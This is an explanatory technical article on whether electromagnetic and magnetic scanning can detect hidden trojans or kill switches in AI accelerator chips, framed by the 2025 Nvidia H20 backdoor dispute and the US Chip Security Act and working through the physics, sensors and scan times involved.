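# Electromagnetic scanning of AI chips for hidden trojans and kill switches

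## Hidden logic in AI chips and the demand to check for it

Electromagnetic scanning is a way to inspect a computer chip from the outside. Currents inside a working chip produce weak electric and magnetic fields. By measuring those fields, or by reflecting a radio signal off the chip, an inspector can learn something about the circuits without opening the package (the substrate, lid and other parts that enclose the silicon). Security researchers use such scans to look for hardware trojans, which are secretly added or altered circuits. It became a practical question whether the method could work on AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, in 2025, when China's internet regulator asked the American company Nvidia whether one of its accelerators contained a backdoor, a hidden way around a device's normal access controls.

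### The H20 dispute

The chip was the H20, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of more powerful models. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also pointed to US lawmakers who wanted tracking on exported chips. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned the public that some foreign chips might carry backdoors from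 the design and manufacturing stage, which their makers could operate with specific signals (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025).

Nvidia denied the charge at once, and at greater length in early August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that any such feature would give attackers a single target, and recalled the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government built-in access and that researchers soon found to be flawed. He compared a GPU with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post argues from policy and history, and contains no measurement, design file or outside audit that a sceptical customer could check.

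The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily asked Nvidia for "convincing security proofs", The Sun reported, and another state outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown". By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

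CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that the public had seen no evidence for the accusation. The part about location had some basis, since engineers had already demonstrated a location check on Nvidia's H100, a more powerful GPU. The regulator offered nothing comparable for remote shutdown.

Much of the informed doubt at the time appeared in readers' comments on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), a short post by a security writer. One reader quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor because the regulator had given so little detail. Another asked how a shutdown command would reach a GPU that sits inside a server, does no networking of its own and runs in a data centre that blocks remote connections.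 The objection is fair, but it applies only to kill switches that need a remote command. Other readers pointed out that a chip could stop unless it regularly received a "stay alive" message. A timer, or a special pattern in the data that the owner feeds to the chip, could also trigger a shutdown without a remote connection.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposal the regulator had in mind was the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in the House in May 2025, alongside a Senate bill from Tom Cotton. It is meant to catch smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

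Huizenga's (2026) proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that go abroad, so that officials can verify whether someone has diverted them. The term covers on-site audits and sworn inventories by a trusted company, as well as location checks by "ping".

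A ping check uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that this needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It also quotes James Petrie, a compute security expert who found in Nvidia's documentation that the processors already hold the necessary key.

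Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. An exporter could therefore comply through audits or a software update, and a scan of the chip would find no new circuit. But the clause does not forbid manufacturers from building an off-switch. The text also lets the department demand "enhanced" mechanisms after a study that includes ways to prevent unauthorised use. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the 2025 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, listed throttling a chip's functions among the measures that such a study would consider.

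By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package with few changes. Congress still had to pass the package.

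Nvidia's position on tracking changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could track the chips, but never put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On 30 November the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia now advertises a product that matches the part of the Chinese claim about location.

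The claim that AI chips contain kill switches remains an allegation, and newer versions of it add no technical evidence. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026). That talk began after the White House briefly barred foreigners from the most advanced American AI models, so it was more about access to software than about chips. In November the columnist Pranjal Sharma warned that the next chips to reach world markets might well contain a kill switch without their buyers' knowledge. Yet Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, also conceded that there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had remotely disabled a customer's chips over export controls. The suspicion persists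 partly because some politicians want the feature. Foster has said openly since 2025 that chips without a proper licence should not start.

### Trojans, triggers and payloads

For example, an inspector might look for a small undisclosed circuit beside the wires that carry numbers from memory to an accelerator's arithmetic units. The circuit would compare each passing 64-bit number with a secret value. If one matched, the circuit would cut off the clock signal that keeps the arithmetic units in step, and the chip would stop calculating.

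The whole hidden circuit is a hardware trojan. Its trigger, the condition that activates it, is the arrival of the secret number. Its payload, what it does once triggered, is to stop the clock. Until the number arrives, the trojan is dormant, meaning that it is present in the chip but appears inactive to any user. This trojan is also a kill switch, because its payload lets someone other than the user disable the chip. Other trojans are not kill switches, such as one that leaks an encryption key but leaves the chip running. A kill switch that the manufacturer fits openly and describes in the manual is not a trojan.

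A trojan can also activate when a counter reaches a set number of hours, when several events occur in a particular order, or when an external signal arrives. Some trojans need no trigger, such as a wire that the attacker has thinned so that it fails under heavy use.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the circuit in the example. A manufacturer tests a chip by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs, and this chip gives the right answer to every input except one. There are 2^64 possible 64-bit numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion random numbers every second would need close to 600 years, on average, to hit the secret one. Factory tests are good at catching defects, which occur in random places and usually corrupt many results, but an attacker chooses the place and the condition so that tests miss them.

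But the trojan has to exist as physical circuitry. To detect the number that triggers it, it must check every number that passes, and its transistors draw a little current each time they switch. Transistors that aren't switching also leak some current. Current uses power and creates a magnetic field. Both are side channels, meaning physical by-products of computation that carry information about it. The term comes from code-breaking, where attackers use power draw or radio emissions to recover secret keys from devices whose mathematics is sound. An inspector can use the same kinds of signal to check whether a chip has more activity than its stated design accounts for.

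Electromagnetic scanning appeals to buyers because it aims to detect the dormant circuit itself, so the inspector does not have to guess what triggers it. It also leaves the chip intact. Grinding an accelerator down layer by layer exposes its wiring, but it destroys the chip and gives direct evidence only about that one specimen. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands of H20s after the ban ended. A scan could in principle cover every unit in a shipment, and an inspector could repeat it years later. It might also be possible without the manufacturer's consent, which matters when the manufacturer is under suspicion.

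A field measurement means little by itself, because an accelerator contains billions of transistors that switch for legitimate reasons. The inspector needs some idea of what the field would look like without the trojan, so the suspect chip is usually compared with a reference chip known to be free of trojans. Whether anyone can provide such a chip depends on who added the hidden function.

### Who inserted the function

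In factory insertion, an untrusted factory alters a sound design during production. Much of the worry about hardware trojans began with this scenario, because many companies design chips that other firms manufacture, often in another country. A clean chip is one that matches the designer's layout. The designer holds the layout files and has good reason to help, since the alteration harms its product too. Obtaining a clean chip is harder. According to CSIS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, so a designer can rarely order the same accelerator from a second factory. Even if it could, a copy from another production line would differ physically from the original. The realistic source is the suspect factory's own output. An inspector scans a few chips, then opens them and checks the circuits against the layout. If the circuits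 match, those scans become the reference for the rest. If the factory altered only certain batches, the others also contain clean chips, but someone has to work out which ones they are.

Designer insertion, in which the company that designs the chip builds the hidden function into every copy, is much closer to what Chinese officials alleged. All H20s would then contain the same circuit and give the same readings, so comparing one with another would not reveal it, however sensitive the probe. A clean chip for comparison would have to be made from the same design without the hidden function. Only the accused designer could supply one, but it may never have made such a chip, and a buyer would have no obvious reason to trust one it offered.

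If the designer adds the function only to an export model, an inspector could partly get round this problem by comparing that model with its counterpart sold elsewhere. But Nvidia lawfully reduced the H20's performance to meet export rules, and every resulting difference from its other GPUs would show up in the comparison too. A related problem arises when a dishonest employee, or the supplier of a ready-made circuit block, slips the function into the design without the company's knowledge. The company would be willing to help, but its own files would contain the trojan, so a chip that matched them perfectly would still be infected.

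The hidden function may also need no circuit of its own. It could be written into firmware, the code that handles internal tasks such as starting the chip and setting its speed. An accelerator can already slow down or shut off to protect itself from overheating, and a few lines of firmware could trigger the same response for another purpose. Sharma describes software, firmware and licensing controls as the typical way to disable a chip remotely. The Chinese regulator did not specify in its statement whether the alleged function in the H20 was in circuits or in code.

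If the hidden function is in firmware, a clean chip is the same silicon running clean code. The manufacturer could supply one by giving independent reviewers the source code and letting them confirm that it produces exactly the firmware on the chip. Outsiders can seldom load their own code, since modern accelerators generally accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. A search for extra circuitry would find nothing, because a firmware function adds none. At best, a scan might detect the code while it runs, but the manufacturer can replace that code after delivery, so a clean result for one version does not apply to the next.

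## How a circuit's current becomes a field outside the package

A magnetic probe can detect a hidden circuit only if the circuit changes the current somewhere in the chip. The size of that change depends on how the circuit uses power. The resulting change in the magnetic field at the probe also depends on the current's path, its distance from the probe and the materials in between.

### What a dormant circuit still draws

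A digital circuit represents each 0 or 1 as a voltage on a wire. To change a 0 to a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the power supply, and charge flows in until the wire reaches the supply voltage. To change it back, another transistor drains the charge to ground. The average power that this switching uses is

P = αCV²f

Here C is the capacitance of the wire and the transistor inputs attached to it, or the charge they hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency in cycles per second, and the activity factor α is the average number of times the wire charges per cycle. Each time the wire charges, the supply delivers a charge CV at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². Half of that energy turns into heat as the wire charges and the other half as it discharges. Dividing the power by the voltage gives the average current, αCVf.

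In a dormant trojan, α is low on most wires but not all. The circuit in the earlier example compares every passing 64-bit number with a secret value. Each of its first 64 gates checks one bit, and with random data its output changes about every other cycle. The gates behind them combine the results. A group of 8 bits matches the secret value once in 256 numbers, and a group of 16 once in 65,536, so the deeper gates hardly switch. Almost all the switching happens right beside the wires that the trojan monitors.

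The trojan's inputs also add capacitance to those wires, so the legitimate circuit that drives them draws slightly more current each time the data change, even if no other part of the trojan switches.

A trojan that counts hours or waits for a sequence of events needs memory cells, which are usually connected to the clock. The clock signal rises and falls once per cycle, so α is 1 on that connection even when the stored values never change. Designers often save power by blocking the clock to idle parts of a chip. An attacker could do the same, but the gate that blocks the clock still has a clock input.

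The trojan's transistors also leak some current even when nothing switches. This leakage is nearly constant over time and depends strongly on temperature, so it is hard to tell apart from the leakage of the billions of transistors around the trojan.

### Why the field fades and blurs

Current flows in loops. It comes from a voltage regulator on the circuit board, passes through the package into the chip's power wiring, crosses the transistors and returns through the ground wiring. A long straight wire on its own would produce a magnetic field that weakens in simple proportion to distance. In a chip, however, the return current flows close by in the opposite direction and cancels most of that field. What remains depends on the loop's magnetic moment m, which is the current multiplied by the area it encloses. On the axis of a small flat loop the field is

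B = μ₀m / (2πr³)

where r is the distance from the loop and μ₀ is a constant of nature, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ tesla-metres per ampere. The formula holds when r is several times the size of the loop. Doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth.

A real chip contains an enormous number of overlapping loops. Monta, Lin and colleagues at Kobe University and the engineering software company Ansys calculated a chip's field in *Silicon-correlated Simulation Methodology of EM Side-channel Leakage Analysis* (2022) by dividing its power wiring into short segments and adding up the contribution of each. Capacitance in the wiring stores charge near the transistors and supplies part of each brief surge, so fast currents tend to circulate in small local loops, while the slower average current comes from the regulator.

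Distance also blurs the field. Above a small horizontal loop, the vertical field is strongest over the centre and falls to half its peak at a sideways distance of about half the probe's height. The loop's spot on a field map is therefore about as wide as the probe is high above the circuit. Two loops closer together than this merge into one spot, so the resolution of a scan is roughly the distance from probe to circuit.

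A better sensor helps only a little, because the field weakens exponentially with distance. If currents in a flat layer alternate in direction and the pattern repeats every length λ, the field at height r is weaker than at the surface by a factor of e^(2πr/λ). At a height of 1 millimetre, the field from a pattern that repeats every millimetre is about 500 times weaker. The field from one that repeats every tenth of a millimetre is more than 10²⁷ times weaker, so no instrument could recover the pattern.

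*Magnetic Field Fingerprinting of Integrated Circuit Activity with a Quantum Diamond Microscope* (Turner, Langellier and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements in which the resolution was about equal to the sensor's distance from the chip's wiring. The team used a diamond whose red glow changes with the magnetic field to map an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can configure. With the packaging removed, the sensor sat within about 10 micrometres of the top wiring and resolved details of about 10 micrometres. On an intact chip, with 500 micrometres of epoxy in between, the resolution was about 500 micrometres.

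All these distances lie in the near field, the region close to a source where the field still carries detail about the currents. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Radiation Based Hardware Assurance and Reliability Monitoring Methods* (Vutukuru, Emmert and Jha, 2024) puts the limit of this region at one tenth of the wavelength divided by 2π, or about 5 millimetres at 1 gigahertz. According to the survey, researchers usually measure the magnetic part of the field there, because surrounding materials and ambient noise disturb it less than the electric part.

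### The signal from one hidden block

Suppose an accelerator has 80 billion transistors, as Nvidia's H100 does, and uses 700 watts at 0.8 volts, which means it draws 875 amps. Suppose it also contains a hidden block of 40,000 transistors, the size Petrie (2025) estimates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* for a circuit that checks whether a chip has a valid licence. The block contains one two-millionth of the chip's transistors. If it uses the same share of the power, it takes 0.35 milliwatts and draws 0.44 milliamps.

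The switching formula gives a similar answer. The block has about 10,000 logic gates. If each charges one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) of capacitance once in ten cycles at 1.5 gigahertz, the block draws just under 1 milliwatt. A proportional share is therefore a reasonable guess for an active block, but a dormant one could easily draw a tenth as much or less.

If the block's current flows around a square loop 100 micrometres on each side, its magnetic moment is 4.4 × 10⁻¹² ampere square metres. The field on the loop's axis is then about 0.9 nanotesla 1 millimetre away. At 3 millimetres it is 27 times weaker, or 0.03 nanotesla. By comparison, the Earth's magnetic field is around 50,000 nanotesla.

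The loop's size is the least certain of these assumptions. If the current flowed through the power wiring in a loop 1 millimetre on each side, the moment would be 100 times larger and the field at 3 millimetres would be about 3 nanotesla. But the block would share that loop with many legitimate circuits, so the map would no longer show where the current came from.

Sensors exist that can measure fields this weak. Oliver, Martynowych and colleagues (2022), in *Vector Magnetic Current Imaging of an 8 nm Process Node Chip*, compare three types by their noise after roughly one second of averaging:

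| Sensor | Approximate noise | Typical distance from the chip's surface |
|---|---|---|
| SQUID, a superconducting sensor that needs deep cooling | 0.001 nanotesla | hundreds of micrometres |
| Diamond | 0.01 nanotesla | about 1 micrometre |
| Giant magnetoresistance sensor, whose electrical resistance changes with the field | 1 nanotesla | about 1 micrometre |

By these figures, a diamond sensor could detect the block from 1 millimetre away in well under a second. Actual chip images are noisier, partly because the sensor divides its light among many pixels. In Turner and colleagues' images of the intact FPGA, the noise was about 2 nanotesla, more than twice the block's field at 1 millimetre.

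Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise by the square root of their number. To make the block's field five times stronger than the noise, an inspector would have to repeat such a measurement about 130 times at 1 millimetre and 95,000 times at 3 millimetres. But averaging doesn't remove slow drift, and Turner and colleagues suspected that an unsteady power supply on the circuit board limited some of their images.

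Many inspectors use a small coil of wire instead. The voltage in the coil is proportional to how quickly the magnetic field through it changes (Awal and Rahman, 2026, *ShieldBypass*), so the coil misses steady leakage current but responds well to fast switching. If the whole 0.9 nanotesla alternated at 1 gigahertz, a single-turn coil 100 micrometres square would produce about 55 nanovolts. The random motion of electrons in an ordinary 50-ohm input creates about 900 nanovolts of noise across a 1-megahertz band. An inspector could reduce the noise to the signal's level by narrowing the band to about 4 kilohertz, or by averaging many repetitions of the same workload.

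The chip's legitimate current is a harder problem than sensor noise. Switching current rises in proportion to the supply voltage, so a voltage drift of 0.4 microvolts would change the total current by as much as the block adds. A probe close to the chip reduces this background because it mostly picks up nearby circuits. If the 875 amps are spread evenly over a die of 800 square millimetres, each square millimetre draws about 1.1 amps. The block then accounts for about one part in 2,500 of the current the probe picks up at a resolution of 1 millimetre, and one part in 22,000 at 3 millimetres.

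Even tiny circuits are easy to detect from much closer. On the opened FPGA, Turner and colleagues measured about 200 nanotesla from a single ring oscillator, a loop of three logic gates that switches non-stop, against noise of 20 nanotesla. They modelled 200 oscillators as a current of about 10 milliamps, or 50 microamps each, roughly a ninth of what the hypothetical block draws. But the FPGA was otherwise idle, and they could subtract an image taken without the oscillator.

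### Measuring through the back of the silicon

Most high-performance chips use flip-chip mounting, in which the die lies face down. Solder bumps connect its transistors and metal wiring to the package substrate below, and the bare back of the silicon faces up, towards the heatsink. This helps an inspector, because a probe above the chip has silicon in front of it instead of many layers of metal, and silicon weakens magnetic fields very little. But the silicon also keeps the probe further from the circuits. A full-thickness wafer measures nearly 0.8 millimetres, so the example's distance of 1 millimetre assumes a probe that almost touches the bare die.

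Monta and colleagues took measurements under similar conditions on a flip-chip they built with 130-nanometre technology, which is more than twenty years old. The chip ran an encryption circuit at 30 megahertz. The coil was 750 micrometres from the circuits, with 350 micrometres of silicon and 400 of the coil's plastic casing in between. The researchers measured two directions of the field at nine positions and averaged 15 repetitions for each recording. They recovered the full 128-bit encryption key from up to 10,000 recordings, so detailed information about a circuit's activity does pass through the back of a flip-chip.

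The same experiment shows how hard it is to locate the source. Most of the encryption circuit lay beneath two of the nine positions, but in one direction of the field the key leaked most strongly at three others. In Monta and colleagues' simulation, drops in the supply voltage clustered tightly around the circuit, but the magnetic field spread across the die and did not peak there. The circuit's current arrives through power wiring that covers the whole chip, and all of that wiring produces a field, so a scan could detect a trojan's current and still point to the wrong place.

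The researchers also knew exactly which calculation the circuit performed, so they could search thousands of recordings for a pattern that matched it. An inspector can't predict the pattern of an unknown trojan in the same way, but might test for suspected designs, such as a circuit that reacts to particular data.

Oliver and colleagues examined a more modern flip-chip, Nvidia's GA106, a graphics chip with about 13 billion transistors. Nvidia supplied the chips and the relevant design information. The team ground the silicon down to 5 micrometres and placed a diamond sensor directly on it. They applied up to 1 volt to test pins, without running any software, and mapped the current in wires 11 micrometres wide. This current produced a field of about 1,000 nanotesla.

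Even so, the solder bumps initially dominated the image, because the microscope's magnets had magnetised the nickel beneath the bumps. Oliver and colleagues removed this background by subtracting an image taken without current. Heat from the current can also alter the nickel's magnetism, so in their early trials they held the chip's temperature constant. Two of the wires ran 8 micrometres apart. When both received the same voltage, the field of one hid the field of the other, so the team had to apply different voltages to tell them apart. An inspector can't switch a hidden circuit on and off, so they can't use this kind of image subtraction on a suspect chip.

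### Lids, heatsinks and power wiring

In normal use, a heatsink or liquid-cooled plate covers an accelerator, and some packages also have a metal lid. These keep the probe several millimetres from the chip. The metal also screens fast-changing fields, because they induce currents in it that oppose them. In copper, a field falls to about a third of its strength within 2 micrometres at 1 gigahertz, 66 micrometres at 1 megahertz and 2 millimetres at 1 kilohertz. A 2-millimetre copper lid therefore blocks signals at the clock frequency almost completely but lets through much of a field that changes only a few hundred times a second. Some high-frequency signal may escape around the edges.

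An inspector could remove the cooling, but a 700-watt chip would overheat within moments. Running the chip slowly enough to stay cool lowers f and α, which weakens the signal from any trojan that switches along with the rest of the chip. The inspector could instead use special cooling that leaves room for a probe.

Awal and Rahman tested how well a coil works through thin shields. They ran three simple programs on a small processor and trained software to recognise which one was running from the field outside the shield. The software was right 59 percent of the time through copper, and 63 and 70 percent through two layered magnetic materials, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They give no score without a shield, so the loss from each shield is unknown. The test was also much easier than a search for a trojan, since one program left the processor idle and another kept it busy with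 arithmetic.

The power wiring in the package produces strong fields of its own. Turner and colleagues simulated thin wires on a chip and thick ones in the substrate 300 micrometres below. The thin wires were clearly visible from 25 micrometres above the chip, but the thick wires dominated at 500 micrometres. Circuits outside the sensor's view also changed the image, because their supply current passed through the area the sensor covered. An accelerator needs far heavier wiring to carry hundreds of amps, so a map from a millimetre or more away is likely to show mainly how power reaches the chip.

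Package wiring can also act as an antenna. *Blindsight* (2018) describes an encryption chip with a built-in voltage regulator that should have hidden its signals. The thin wires that connected the encryption circuit's supply and ground to the package emitted a signal directly, even when the regulator was on. Such emissions might help an inspector detect unusual activity, but they reveal little about where the circuit is because they come from the wires.

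Newer chips may move the power wiring to the back of the silicon, as in PowerVia, a design Intel announced in 2021. Manufacturers mount such a chip the other way up, with its power wiring towards the package. The signal wiring and a supporting silicon wafer then lie between the transistors and a probe above the chip, instead of silicon alone.

### Interposers and memory stacks

An AI accelerator often contains more than one die. In the H100 and similar products, a GPU die sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with fine wiring, connects them from below. Every part carries current, and a probe measures the sum of their fields. Oliver and colleagues point out that many different three-dimensional arrangements of current can produce exactly the same field, so a map alone can't show which layer a signal comes from. They isolated the middle layer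 of a multilayer circuit board by subtracting images of the layers above and below, but they could do this only because they had designed the board so that each layer could run separately.

Signals also cross from one die to another. Simulations in *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) indicate that a small antenna in one die could pick up activity from the power line of a facing die. The paper treats this as a way to steal data, but the same coupling could make a hidden circuit's signal appear in the wiring of a neighbouring die that has no such circuit.

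Researchers at QuantumDiamonds, which makes diamond microscopes, have imaged current inside a stacked package. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues, 2025) compares a faulty and a working Apple A12, a phone processor with memory on top of it. The researchers sent a constant 100 microamps through each, less than a quarter of the hypothetical block's current. The current split into two branches in the working package, but in the faulty one it followed a single path to a small component, where an X-ray scan then revealed a crack.

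This is good evidence that magnetic sensors can trace very small currents in buried wiring. However, Bisgin and colleagues had removed the packages from their circuit boards, rewired them, and ran no software on them. They could also turn the current off and subtract the background. They list memory stacks and interposers like those in AI accelerators as future work. The *2025 Quantum Diamond Workshop Findings Report* (2025) also treats measurement through a package as needing further development, including guidance for users on interpreting the results.

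### Shields that also keep inspectors out

Attackers can also use the back of a flip-chip. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so someone who removes the lid and thins the die can watch transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. AMD published advice for customers at high risk after a researcher used light to recover protected data from one of its older FPGAs. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* suggests enclosures that detect tampering, and coatings or resin that make the die harder to reach. Each of these would also keep a magnetic probe at a distance.

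In late 2026 AMD announced a version of this protection inside the package. Its Versal TR chips have a second die, full of sensors, that covers the whole back of the main one. If someone tampers with the protective die or removes it, the chip won't start, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD hasn't explained the cryptographic link between the two dies, but it probably prevents an attacker from fitting a substitute.

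The protective die would put more silicon and metal between the probe and the main circuits, and its electronics would add to the background signal. Removing it would make it impossible to scan the chip while it runs. AMD's product page has no public link to the documents that define which attacks the chip resists, so it is unclear whether the sensors would react to a coil outside the package. Independent laboratories can't test this until samples arrive in the second half of 2027. TechRadar reports that AMD is aiming the chips at defence, finance, networking and critical infrastructure. The announcement doesn't extend the protection to data-centre GPUs.

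## Listening to a running chip with magnetic probes

A passive scan records the field a chip produces as it works, without sending any signal into the chip. The usual equipment is a small coil of wire, an amplifier, an oscilloscope and a motorised stage that moves the coil over the package.

### From workload to map

The inspector first chooses a workload, a short program with fixed input data that the chip can repeat many times. On an accelerator, it could multiply two tables of known numbers. At the start of each run, the chip or its circuit board sends an electrical pulse that triggers the oscilloscope to start recording the coil's voltage. Each recording is called a trace. The inspector collects many traces at one position, aligns them by clock cycle, and averages them. The stage then moves the coil to the next point on a grid.

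The result is an average trace for every point. The voltages at any one moment form a map of the field at that moment. The inspector can also split each trace into its frequencies and draw a map for each frequency. Splitting the traces into short time windows beforehand shows how the frequencies change over time, but a 1-microsecond window can only separate frequencies that are at least about 1 megahertz apart.

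Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, scanned an FPGA in this way with a coil 1.25 millimetres across. They measured the swing in voltage at 64 points, and it rose from 32–37 millivolts to 60–80 when they added an encryption circuit to the chip. They then left the coil over the busiest area and recorded traces while the chip encrypted 1,000 different inputs. One trojan started to leak the encryption key after four particular inputs arrived in order, and the traces from then on formed a clearly separate group. The 64-point scan only helped the researchers choose where to place the coil, and they detected the trojan only after it had been triggered.

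Averaging works only if the traces line up. Kondziela's team at the security company NCC Group ran into this when it recorded signals from a USB security key, as Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, recounts. The device waits for its user's touch before it answers a request, and the team imitated the touch with a mechanical relay. The relay took a slightly different time to close on each attempt, while the oscilloscope started recording after a set delay, so the team needed several attempts to get usable traces. An accelerator is far less forgiving. If the start times vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, averaging multiplies a signal of frequency f by

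e^(−(2πfσ)²/2)

At 1.5 gigahertz, a timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds removes about a third of the signal, and 0.3 nanoseconds removes 98 percent. At 30 megahertz, the speed of the encryption chip that Monta and colleagues measured, 0.3 nanoseconds removes only 0.2 percent, so timing errors this small barely affect experiments on slow chips. An accelerator's clock speed also changes with temperature and load, so the inspector would have to set a fixed clock speed before starting.

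### Choosing the coil, height, step and workload

A larger coil picks up more signal from a small current loop until it is wide enough to also catch the field lines coming back down around the loop, which partly cancel the ones rising out of it. For a round coil directly above a small loop, the voltage is highest when the coil's radius is 1.4 times its height above the loop. A smaller coil resolves more detail, but making it much narrower than its height gains little, because distance has already blurred the field by about that much.

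Small coils are fairly easy to make. Kondziela's team made a loop half a millimetre wide by winding the inner wire of a thin cable around a drill bit. The loop's signal was so weak that the team needed three amplifiers in series, which together increased the voltage about 1,000 times. Within two weeks the team could see the features of the signal that reveal the secret key, but it ran out of time before recovering the key.

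The coil should sit as low as the package and cooling allow, and at the same height for every measurement. A small loop's field weakens with the cube of distance, so raising the coil from 1 millimetre to 1.03 lowers the reading by about 9 percent. The hypothetical hidden block of 40,000 transistors adds one part in 2,500 to the current that a probe picks up at 1 millimetre. If the background followed the same cube law, an inspector comparing two chips would have to match the height to within 0.13 micrometres to keep the error smaller than the block's contribution. The background comes from larger loops and varies less steeply, but slight warping of a package could still hide the block.

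A grid with steps of half the coil's height above the chip is fine enough. At a height of 1 millimetre, half-millimetre steps can capture any pattern that repeats every millimetre or more, and finer patterns lose over 99.8 percent of their strength before reaching the coil.

An oscilloscope has to take at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency it records. Tahghigh and Salmani's oscilloscope took 500 million samples a second, so it could capture signals up to 250 megahertz, well below the clock frequency of an accelerator. Faster sampling captures shorter events, but the wider bandwidth also lets in more noise, which grows with the square root of the bandwidth. For the 50-ohm input considered earlier, 900 nanovolts of noise in a 1-megahertz band becomes about 28 microvolts in a 1-gigahertz band.

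The workload is the hardest choice, because the inspector doesn't know where the trojan is or what data it monitors. Scanning the chip while it runs a program that uses only the arithmetic units reveals little about a circuit attached to the memory controller. Each extra workload requires another scan, and so does measuring each extra direction of the magnetic field, unless the probe contains several coils.

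### Averaging and scan time

Averaging n traces reduces random noise by a factor of √n if the noise in each trace is unrelated to the noise in the others. If the noise in each trace has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum of n traces has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², leaving σ²/n. The noise in the average therefore has standard deviation σ/√n, so reducing noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many traces.

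The hidden block produced about 55 nanovolts in a small coil 1 millimetre away. An inspector would need to average 6.7 million traces to reduce 28 microvolts of noise to a fifth of that signal. If one run of the workload takes a millisecond, this is almost two hours at a single point. An inspector who knew the signal's exact frequency could filter out all others and would need only about 7 milliseconds of recording. But the most likely frequency is the clock's, where the legitimate circuits also produce a strong signal. Their activity repeats in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

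For a whole scan the time is

T = N(t₀ + nt₁)

where N is the number of grid points, t₀ the time to move the coil and let it settle, and t₁ the time for one trace. The table assumes a package 60 millimetres square, 1 second per move and 1 millisecond per trace.

| Step | Grid points | 1,000 traces per point | 10,000 traces per point | 100,000 traces per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 900 | 30 minutes | 2.8 hours | 25 hours |
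| 1 mm | 3,600 | 2 hours | 11 hours | 4 days |
| 0.5 mm | 14,400 | 8 hours | 44 hours | 17 days |
| 0.1 mm | 360,000 | 8 days | 46 days | 14 months |

With 6.7 million traces per point, even the 1-millimetre grid would take about nine months. Scanning only the 800 square millimetres of the main die cuts scan times by more than three quarters. An inspector could also do a quick, coarse scan first and then rescan the places that look odd, but the coarse scan might miss a weak signal.

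### What coils have found

Most published tests use FPGAs because researchers can load the same chip with a clean design and then with one that contains a trojan. Vutukuru and colleagues describe a test by Balasch, Gierlichs and Verbauwhede (2015) whose trojan closely resembles the one in the secret-number example. It was an 80-bit comparator, a circuit that checks 80 bits against a stored value, hidden beside an encryption circuit. The researchers moved a small commercial coil over the FPGA and tested at each point whether the average field differed from that of a clean design. Their maps revealed the comparator and its location. The method needed a clean design for comparison, and the FPGA belonged to a family from the early 2000s, with larger and far fewer transistors than an accelerator.

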